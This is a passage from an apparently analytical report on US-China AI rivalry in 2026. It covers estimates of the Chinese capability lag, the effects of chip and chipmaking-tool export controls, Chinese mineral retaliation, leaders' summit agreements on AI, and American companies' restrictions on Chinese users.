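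The two governments may also disagree about the risk. If one puts it at 15 per cent and the other at 1 per cent, the less worried government will race, and with a C of 4 the more worried one does best to race too. Evidence about how dangerous advanced systems are could therefore encourage restraint more than better inspections would. Rendall and colleagues suggest that joint research on AI safety might succeed even if more ambitious agreements fail. Such research could give both governments results that neither would have to take on the other's word.

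## How large the American lead is and what chip controls did to it

Whether the United States should protect its AI lead, use it to spend more time on safety or ignore it depends on how long the lead is. Most estimates from 2026 put Chinese models four to eight months behind American ones. The estimates differ partly because the gap changed during the year and partly because they measure different things.

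### The gap in months

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, American developers have made every frontier model since 2023. Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

In May 2026 Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the gap is also a rough measure of the American lead over China. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the frontier model of the time was not clearly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on the index.

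Epoch counted an open model as having caught up when its rival was "not clearly better", meaning that the open model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of repeated estimates made from random samples of the test results. If Epoch had required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag would have been six months. By that stricter rule, for example, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was still behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro. K2.6 came out in April with a score of 151.6, and Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Epoch adds that its estimates of the lag may be too low, because open models do worse on private tests and American companies sometimes hold back their best models.

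CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a lag of about eight months when it tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April. Its method comes from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI fitted its estimates to the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests. It estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of tasks at the difficulty where V4 Pro solves half.

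In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro had matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI used some tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including private ones that no developer could have trained on. In one of these, PortBench, a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent, although both scored 96 per cent on a public set of competition mathematics problems. As an American agency, CAISI has some interest in finding an American lead, but it committed to its tests before it saw the results.

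The lag also depends on the skill. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable overall as an American model six months older, but in cyberattacks it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. The British government's AI Security Institute similarly found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short cyber tasks and nearly seven months behind on longer simulated attacks. The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

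Newer figures are at the upper end of that range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in cyber skills. Epoch and UK AISI use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap had grown since July.

| Source | What it compared | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and Chinese models, general ability | Since 2023 | 7 months on average |
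| Epoch AI | Best closed and open-weight models, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | June 2026 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, cyber skills | June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber skills | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

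### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which many people thought had closed the gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that, according to the evaluator Arena, K3 beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models at building the visible parts of websites. In Arena's general text ranking it placed above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and its price was 40 per cent lower. Arena ranks models by asking users which of two answers they prefer. This measures something customers care about, but users can't easily judge the hardest work a model can do.

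*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published by the British and American governments a week later, tested K3 on harder tasks. The testers asked K3 to build attacks using 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, running code of its own choice, while the best American models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

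K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, which was an advance for open-weight models. The evaluators call their results preliminary. They tested only cyber skills, and they turned off some of the American models' safeguards to measure those models' full ability. Still, cyber skills are close to what worries governments, and K3 had not erased the American lead in them.

By late November the best Chinese model looked further behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* compares scores on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47. The index's tests had recently changed, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap was new. Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could reach nine months, a projection based on a September estimate of three to six months and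 the assumption that tighter restrictions will slow Chinese developers down.

### Why scores, months and use disagree

In early October the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead at 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 on the LiveBench tests, compared with 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. Eleven days later Epoch published its estimate that the American lead was six to seven months.

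Both can be right, because a test leaves little room for a lead to show when the best models already answer nearly everything correctly. In CAISI's results on a set of difficult science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96, a gap of only six points, though V4 Pro made two and a half times as many mistakes. On PortBench the same two models were 34 points apart.

How many months a gap in scores represents depends on how fast the frontier moves. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. At that rate, a gap of 8 points equals about seven months. At 6 points a year, the rate for models without such reasoning, the same gap would equal 16 months. So if the leader speeds up, a follower's gap in scores can widen even if its lag in months doesn't.

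Developers also release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has the same score as an earlier American one. Suppose American models scored 50 in November and 56 in February, and a Chinese model scores 52 in June. The lag is seven months if measured from the November model and four if measured from the February model. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 52 in December, which gives a lag of six months. The pseudonymous writer scaling01 describes these three methods in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and prefers fitting a line. That seems sensible, since the first method overstates the lag and the second understates it.

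All such lags describe past progress. In June, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 had matched an American model only 3.4 months older. Both scored about 51 points on Artificial Analysis' index, but the best American model by then had 60. The 3.4 months measure how much earlier an American developer reached GLM-5.2's level, but do not show how long a Chinese developer will need to reach 60. Catching up could take much longer after a sudden American advance. UK AISI warns that its estimate does not predict when open models will match the jump in cyber skills that two American models made in April.

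Most customers don't need the best model, so a lead in quality need not mean an equal lead in use. Graylin, who sees AI models as a commodity, told DW in *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) that 98 per cent of customers would not pay 10 to 20 times more for a slightly better model. He gives no source for the figure, but Chinese models' large share of traffic on OpenRouter is consistent with his point. A model can also become much more useful once it passes a certain level of quality. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, the DeepSeek model that alarmed investors in January 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming jobs that made Anthropic rich.

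Low prices can partly make up for lower ability. One attempt at UK AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the price of one Opus attempt would buy about 70 DeepSeek attempts. Extra attempts help a model that sometimes succeeds, but not one that always gets stuck at the same step.

Which gap matters depends on the argument. A decisive strategic advantage would depend on the best models, including those that companies have not released. In Ding's theory of diffusion, how widely AI is used matters more. The governance researcher Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that American debate often mixes the two. Commentators kept describing China as catching up even though evaluations kept showing it months behind, partly because they counted other Chinese strengths as progress at the frontier. When Qian asked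 people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

### The gap in computing power

The United States is much further ahead in computing power than in models. On average, the four largest American cloud companies each planned to spend about nine times as much in 2026 as Alibaba planned to invest per year. Export controls do not account for all of this gap, since Chinese developers, especially start-ups, also have less capital.

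Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest AI processors in 2026, and its competitor Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000, according to Chan's testimony to Congress. These totals overstate China's computing power relative to Nvidia's, because each processor calculates more slowly than Nvidia's best and has less memory. Huawei compensates by wiring hundreds of its processors into one large system, which uses more electricity for the same work.

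American and Chinese developers also differ in how much computation they use to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro took about 10 trillion trillion operations (10²⁵). OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, took nearly seven times as many, and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, about 50 times as many. Epoch labels both American figures speculative.

However, Chinese developers have had more computing power than the rules suggest. Chan names smuggling and the use of data centres abroad among the likely reasons they have stayed close to the American frontier. Developers can also keep using chips bought before a ban. DeepSeek, for instance, reported training its V3 model on the H800, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023.

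Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips, but the effects of the November 2026 rental rule gave some idea of how much computing power Chinese companies had been renting. According to reports collected by Tom's Hardware, within days data centres in Asia had spare capacity, and Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, had postponed releases for lack of advanced chips. If those reports are right, renting had made up for much of the shortage that the controls on shipments were meant to create.

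### Whether scarcity held China back or helped it

Chinese executives have said that the controls hurt. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips and had never been money. An executive might blame a shortage for other failings, but Zhipu's reported delay also suggests that the controls hurt. Chan also concludes that they slowed Chinese AI in the near term.

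The opposing account became popular after DeepSeek's success in January 2025. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress, because engineers who could not buy more chips had to learn to make better use of the ones they had. Chan describes several of their methods. A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. Sparse attention saves computation by relating each word to only some of the earlier ones. Quantisation stores numbers less precisely, so a parameter might take 4 bits of memory instead of 16. American companies use such methods too, but Chan considers them much more central to Chinese research, largely out of necessity.

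Chinese developers seem to be efficient. CAISI found V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, and Epoch estimates that it took roughly a seventh of the computing power to train. But it came out eight months later, when everybody's methods had improved, and it may have learned from the outputs of American models. A fairer comparison is between two open-weight models from the summer of 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which came out within two weeks of each other and took almost the same amount of computing power to train. Qwen scored 145.8 on Epoch's index and the OpenAI model 140.8. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, though, and OpenAI probably saved its best methods for the models it sells.

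Even if scarcity did make Chinese engineers more efficient, the controls didn't necessarily backfire. What a developer can achieve depends roughly on its computing power multiplied by its efficiency. If the controls cut a company's computing power to a third, scarcity would have to make it three times as efficient as it would otherwise have become just to offset the loss. Brookings shows that engineers tried to make up for the shortage, but gives no evidence that they more than made up for it. It also acknowledges that it relied on DeepSeek's own claims about its costs. American companies can also copy published methods and apply them to many more chips.

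Scarcity also explains only part of Kimi K3's success. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center, told DW that much of it came from the talent, infrastructure and resources that went into the model.

Brookings argues more convincingly that if China learns to use chips efficiently and later makes plenty of its own, it will have both advantages. Whether that happens depends more on chip factories than on software.

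### Chips and the tools to make them

The controls on finished chips gave Chinese chipmakers customers. Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of China's AI chip market before 2023, and by 2025 Chinese companies had 41 per cent, about half of it Huawei's. Chan thinks American restrictions pushed Beijing into a much larger effort to supply itself. That is plausible, but market share exaggerates the effect, because a ban on Nvidia's best products would raise the Chinese share even if Chinese factories made no more chips than before. And in 2014, long before the controls, China had already announced its ambition to lead the industry.

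The controls on chipmaking tools limit how many chips those companies can make. The most advanced factories draw circuits on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only ASML sells and China cannot buy. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, has to use older machines with a longer wavelength and expose the same layer several times to draw equally fine lines. Each extra step takes time and money and can ruin some chips. If each step spoiled 3 per cent of the remaining chips, ten extra steps would spoil about 26 per cent in total.

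Chan calls this manufacturing capacity China's main near-term bottleneck. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but he expects commercial use to be years away. Meanwhile, Chinese manufacturers are trying to increase their output fivefold with the older machines.

The evidence that controls hold China back is therefore stronger for chipmaking tools than for chips. Smugglers can hide processors in a shipment of ordinary computers, and until November developers could rent them legally. A lithography machine is harder to smuggle because it fills a room, and it needs its maker's engineers to keep it running. Tool controls also give Beijing a reason to develop its own equipment, and Chinese companies are already testing an older type of machine made in China. But copying such a complicated machine takes longer than renting processors from a data centre in Malaysia.

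It can therefore make sense to sell China some advanced chips while strictly restricting chipmaking tools. This would reduce both demand for Huawei's processors and the company's ability to make them. Restricting chips while selling tools would give Huawei a protected market and the means to supply it. But selling chips would help Chinese AI developers right away, so the choice depends partly on whether the next two years matter more than the next ten.

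### What would settle the question

Measuring the effect of the controls requires knowing how far behind China would be without them. The controls have gained the United States three months if China would otherwise have been four months behind instead of seven, but nothing if a lack of capital would have kept it seven months behind anyway. Epoch's comparison cannot show which is true, because it starts in 2023, after the first broad controls.

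Estimating how much chip controls changed the American lead would require knowing how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without them, given the money they had. Because supply was limited, some of those chips would have come out of American data centres, slowing American developers a little too. The estimate would also depend on how efficient Chinese developers would have become with more chips, and how much Beijing would have spent on Huawei if Nvidia had remained a reliable supplier. All of these quantities are unknown.

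The rule on rented computing power offers a partial test of how much chips matter. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's processors, so it should suffer less from the rule than companies that depended on renting Nvidia's abroad. If those companies' models fall further behind in 2027 while DeepSeek's keep pace, chips were probably an important constraint. The result will be harder to interpret because American developers strengthened their defences against distillation at about the same time, and Tom's Hardware reports that this is a problem for DeepSeek in particular.

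### Whether a lead of this size would grow

In Bostrom's model of AI that improves itself, a rival six months behind falls further and further behind the leader because progress keeps accelerating. Epoch AI's index shows no such acceleration since September 2024. The frontier has risen at a constant rate, at which a six-month lead always equals 7 points. The shift to reasoning models more than doubled the earlier rate, so a single change in method can widen the capability gap that a six-month lead represents, even without self-improvement.

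Cunningham and colleagues (2026) judged in September that the feedback from AI to AI research was not yet self-sustaining. Feedback can speed up progress without reaching that point. Suppose each improvement in AI helps researchers produce a further improvement *r* times as large. If *r* is below 1, the later gains shrink, and the total is 1/(1 − *r*) times the original improvement, or twice the original when *r* is 0.5. The feedback is self-sustaining only if *r* is at least 1, because each round then produces at least as much as the last.

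Amodei's account of much faster progress since the summer is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' judgement, though it sounds more dramatic. So is the doubling in a year that one group found at Anthropic, which is just what an *r* of 0.5 would produce. A company can also write code twice as fast without its models improving twice as fast, if experiments still have to wait for chips.

Better tools would matter more if *r* came close to 1. Suppose a Chinese developer's AI is slightly less useful for research, so its *r* is 0.1 lower.

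| American *r* | Chinese *r* | American progress | Chinese progress | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.2 times |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 3.3 times | 2.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 times | 5 times | 2 times |

The same small difference in tools gives an American developer a 20 per cent speed advantage at first and a 100 per cent advantage later. A chip shortage could produce such a difference, because AI systems that do research need computing power both to operate and to test their ideas. The controls could therefore widen the gap much more in a few years than they have so far, but only if AI research becomes nearly self-sustaining before China can make enough chips of its own.

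## How the two governments answered chip restrictions

Chip controls could make rivalry worse if each government takes the other's restrictions as proof of hostility. Beijing might conclude that Washington wants China to fail and retaliate, which would confirm American fears. If this account is right, restrictions should keep escalating and talks on AI become harder. China has retaliated several times since late 2024. But the two governments have also suspended some of their harshest measures, and Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026.

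### Mineral controls

China can withhold minerals much as the United States can withhold chips. In 2025, China produced 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, which chipmakers use, and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite, according to US government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. That October, three days after Washington tightened its chip rules, it announced a licence requirement for graphite. In December 2024, the day after the Biden administration issued controls on memory chips and chipmaking tools, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and ordered stricter checks on graphite.

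The timing of China's December ban strongly suggests that it was a response to the chip controls. Chinese officials, however, usually justify their export controls on grounds of national security, not retaliation. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, told the Global Times that the export controls protect China's security and help prevent international instability (*China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

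Not every Chinese mineral control was a response to chip restrictions. In April 2025, China restricted seven rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China imposed much broader rare-earth controls in October, which CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* treats as a response to a September American rule that extended export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

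| American step | Chinese response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024: controls on memory chips and chipmaking tools | Ban on exports of several minerals to the United States | China suspended the ban in November 2025; the American controls stayed |
| April 2025: worldwide tariffs | Controls on seven rare earths | Tariffs fell under the truce, but American officials still complained of short supplies in September 2026 |
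| September 2025: restrictions extended to subsidiaries | Broad rare-earth controls in October | Both governments shelved their measures |
| November 2026: remote-access rule | Threat of countermeasures | The minerals ban remained suspended |

Beijing has retaliated against tariffs and chip controls in the same way, so lifting the chip controls alone would probably not have prevented the clashes of 2025.

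### The truce of October 2025

Trump and Xi reached a truce in Busan, South Korea, in late October 2025. The White House called it "a massive victory" in a fact sheet reprinted by The Nation (*Fact Sheet*). According to GZERO Media, however, Trump backed down because Chinese retaliation had worked.

Retaliation can lead to a truce even when neither side wants to harm the other for its own sake. Suppose an American rule benefits the United States by 2 and hurts China by 5, while a Chinese minerals ban hurts the United States by 4 and China by 1. With both in force, the United States is at −2 and China at −6, and suspending both would return each to 0. Even if China cared only about its own payoff, it would have reason to impose the ban if the chance of a joint suspension was above 1 in 6.

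In this example, the United States would accept the suspension only if its rivalry weight were below 1/3. Above that, it would rather keep both measures in force, because they hurt China more than they hurt the United States. Retaliation can therefore come from a state with no interest in relative gains, but a truce is hard to explain if both states see the dispute as zero-sum.

The truce left the main chip controls in place. Both governments could still regard AI as a zero-sum contest while bargaining over trade, or they could be using the pause to prepare for the next dispute. Miller argues in *The chip war's next battleground* that the two countries were already preparing for another test of strength before November 2026 and looking for weak points in each other's supply chains.

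### Fewer Nvidia chips and more Chinese ones

Beijing became less willing to buy Nvidia's chips as Washington eased restrictions on selling them, which simple retaliation doesn't explain. In July 2025, about two weeks after the United States agreed to license the H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied that there were any. Beijing also restricted imports of the H200 after Trump approved its sale.

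US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a different reason for the weak demand, saying in November 2026 that there had been "a paucity of orders" for the H200 because China was trying to build its own chip industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Even at $20,000 a chip, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales to the region in the three months to October would amount to only 120,000 chips, a small fraction of the number Washington had approved.

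According to GZERO Media, Nvidia had argued that exports would make China dependent on American chips. Anyone in Beijing who believed this had a good reason to limit purchases, and Washington's reversals on H20 exports in 2025 gave them another. Past controls can therefore encourage decoupling by making a supplier look unreliable, even if nobody in Beijing thinks AI has only one winner.

China was already paying to build its own chip industry before the AI controls began. Its main national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 (47 per cent more) and 344 billion in 2024 (69 per cent more than in 2019). The controls may have strengthened the policy, but some of the increase may also reflect the industry's growth, and Washington had already blacklisted Huawei before the 2019 round.

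Purchases of chipmaking tools changed more clearly. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to an estimate in *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (Hindustan Times, 2026). Chinese companies also bought foreign machines while they still could, and their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024.

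### The response to the November 2026 rule

Washington issued its rule on remote access to AI chips on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen. The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, 2026). Long-arm jurisdiction here means applying American law outside the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Both ministries claimed the rule went against understandings between the two countries' leaders.

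China could easily have retaliated by letting the suspension of its minerals ban expire on 27 November, which would have brought the ban back. Instead, the commerce ministry extended the suspension by two months. Zhou presented the extension as goodwill. Bonnie Glaser, of the German Marshall Fund, stressed to Voice of America that it was limited, because general licensing requirements and a ban on exports to American military users remained in force.

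China may have held back because it saw the rule as a product of disputes in Washington that Trump could still contain. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg in a report carried by NDTV that Trump was "Xi's best option". She thought Beijing should work with the friendlier members of his administration and not reimpose the rare-earth controls, because doing so would wreck the truce.

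On 30 November China announced that exporters of certain legged robots, including ones that can move at 20 kilometres an hour or faster, would need licences from 29 December. The commerce ministry said these robots could be used for reconnaissance and bomb disposal (Xinhua, 2026). *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026) suggests the move could signal that China intends to exploit its near-monopoly in robot supply chains.

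It is unclear whether the licences were a response to the chip rule. They apply to exports generally, and Beijing might also have been responding to Washington's plan, announced five days earlier, for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. The controls could also harm China. Shares in the robot maker Unitree, which earns over 40 per cent of its revenue abroad, fell by about 8 per cent, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026). The same article mentions a Reuters report that limits on some AI products would follow.

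### What the leaders agreed about AI

The governments kept talking about AI throughout these disputes. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and both governments announced the agreement. The channel could help if, for example, an AI system developed in one country attacked computers in the other and the victim needed to know whether the attack was deliberate.

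The two governments also announced a continuing dialogue but gave it different names. Axios reported in September that the US called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and expected another exchange by November. The Chinese statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Reuters. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Xi wrote on arriving in Washington that the countries should be "partners, not rivals" (*US says China trade truce extended as Trump welcomes Xi*, 2026).

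The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November are harder to reconcile, partly because the White House did not immediately publish its own account. The American version comes from interviews and press conferences.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Humans must be involved in military decisions made by AI (Bessent) | The two countries should ensure that AI remains under human control (Xi) |
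| Safety rules | The leaders agreed on "joint guardrails" and both want moderate regulation (Trump) | The two countries will cooperate more on AI |
| Chips | The H200 is still the best chip China may buy (Bessent) | No mention in the summary of the meeting |

Bessent described an agreement, but the official Chinese account describes a proposal by Xi about AI in general (Rediff, 2026). Bessent's wording also varied. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that both sides opposed launching a "major military operation" without a human. A drone that chose its own target in a minor clash would break the first rule but perhaps not the second.

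Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government explained how the understanding would work. It does seem to go further than the one from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. About two weeks after that, the Biden administration issued its December chip controls. Agreements on military AI and new controls have therefore come close together under both presidents.

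BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed on minimum safety measures but doesn't explain what they are. On the day of the meeting, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He could consistently support a bilateral agreement and oppose a global one, but his statements don't commit either government to any particular limit.

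Bessent gave the clearest explanation of how the United States could race and cooperate at once. He told CNBC that staying ahead in AI and keeping humans involved in military decisions were "two very different" matters (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). This view treats only some parts of AI as a contest. But the chip rule may have made safety talks harder. The economist Guo Shan told CNA that such talks had probably become less likely since the Nvidia scandal, because Beijing saw infighting in Washington and did not know whom to talk to.

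### How long the truce runs

Parts of the truce expire at different times, so reports give different end dates. The main truce, which covers the tariff relief and the pause on China's broad rare-earth controls, was due to end in November 2026, but a two-month extension agreed in September moved the date to 10 January 2027. The separate suspension of the minerals ban runs until 27 January. BigGo Finance reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to maintain the truce, but Miller notes that they did not extend it.

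A longer deal is not ready. The two governments have negotiated tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction (some reports give the combined figure of $60 billion), but they have not set a starting date. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, less than four weeks before the main deadline.

Congress could disrupt the talks before then. On 4 December the annual defence bill, which included three chip measures, had still not passed. One of them, the Match Act, would restrict sales of most of the older lithography machines that China can still buy. Chim Lee, an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit, told CNA that its restrictions were likely to be "a pretty big red line" for Beijing. Beijing had condemned all three measures in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

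Eastland reports that lawmakers softened the Match Act slightly. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of being banned from it entirely, and Washington would negotiate with allies before imposing controls on their companies. These changes may reassure the Netherlands and Japan more than China, since China would still lose access to the tools.

### Whether rivalry caused the controls or the controls caused rivalry

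Governments viewed AI as an international competition before the 2022 chip controls, so the controls cannot have created that view. In 2017 China's State Council called AI a new focus of international competition, and American companies were already warning Washington about a race with China. In September 2022, three weeks before the first broad chip controls, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. Concern about relative position clearly helped cause the controls.

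But 2022 is a somewhat arbitrary starting point. The Netherlands had barred ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China since 2019, the year the United States blacklisted Huawei. Chinese officials could have decided then that Washington meant to hold their country back. People also react to restrictions they expect, as Chinese chipmakers did when they rushed to buy foreign machines, so the order of events is less informative than it looks.

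Domestic politics is a third explanation, especially for the November rule. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over an affair with a suspected Chinese spy who was an executive at the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. GZERO Media describes the rule as an attempt to calm the public outcry. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, Chen Hong, a scholar at East China Normal University, similarly blamed domestic pressure and power struggles between American departments. Hindustan Times adds that bills to restrict chip technology had been stuck in Congress for more than a year before the scandal.

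Rivalry still matters. An executive's affair would hardly have changed export policy if Americans had not already feared losing chips to China. But the timing of a new restriction can have more to do with a scandal or an election than with a change in how governments see AI.

Trump's statements give little sign that controls changed his view. In September, while his administration was still allowing H200 sales to China, he remarked that whoever wins AI wins. On 20 November, the day after the remote-access rule took effect, he repeated the remark almost word for word and announced joint guardrails at the same press conference. One politician's slogan is weak evidence. Records of what officials in both countries thought before and after each restriction would be better evidence, but governments rarely publish them.

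The sequence of moves supports a narrower claim, that chip controls prompted at least some Chinese countermeasures, which in turn gave Americans a reason to depend less on China. That could push the countries apart even if neither government's rivalry weight changed, because each would have less to lose from the next dispute. If Congress passes the Match Act, Beijing could respond by withholding minerals, continuing the pattern of 2024 and 2025. Closing the AI incident channel would be a new kind of response, and much stronger evidence that chip controls damage cooperation on safety.

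## What happened when access to models was restricted

Chips and minerals have to cross a border, but a company that keeps its AI model on its own servers can cut off a foreign customer in minutes. American companies began tightening their limits on Chinese users in 2024. In June 2026 the US government used export law to bar foreigners from two American models, and within a month China was discussing limits on its own models.

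### Company bans on Chinese users

OpenAI had never officially served China, but many Chinese developers used its models, often through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. Some could also connect directly to its API, the interface that lets other companies' software send requests to a model. In June 2024 OpenAI warned that it would start blocking API traffic from unsupported countries, which also included Russia, Iran and North Korea. Caixin Global's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) gives the starting date as 9 July.

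OpenAI did not explain the timing. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024) notes that the company had recently cut off at least five covert influence operations, and that Washington increasingly wanted to keep advanced AI from China. Lu's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China* suggests that OpenAI may also have worried about Chinese developers using its models' outputs to improve their own models.

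The block was easy to get around. Developers could still route requests through other countries or buy access from intermediaries. Businesses in China could also use OpenAI's models through Azure, the cloud service of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer. On the day many Chinese businesses learned of the block, Microsoft published a guide to moving their work to Azure. Lu attributes the companies' different approaches to sales targets in China, which Microsoft had and OpenAI did not.

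Anthropic barred customers in China too, but Chinese companies kept using its Claude models through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025 it began refusing any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in an unsupported country. A Shenzhen company's subsidiary in Singapore, for instance, lost its right to use Claude.

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that Chinese law can force companies to share data or help the intelligence services. It adds that such companies could use Claude to improve their own models and "compete globally" with American and allied firms. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an executive, speaking to the Financial Times, stressed the military and intelligence risks.

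If Anthropic's later account is right, the ban did not keep Chinese developers out. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also produce, so the accusation depends on evidence that the accounts were working together. The number of exchanges also does not show how much the Chinese models gained from them.

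Anthropic accepts that distillation is legitimate when a company does it with its own models. None of the three companies it accused had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. The US government later accused half a dozen Chinese companies, including Z.ai and Alibaba's AI unit, and China's government called the accusations unfounded. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) points out that the two governments would have to agree on which kinds of distillation are improper and how to gather evidence to settle the dispute.

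### The American order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went to selected organisations for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing. Claude Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, went on sale to the public.

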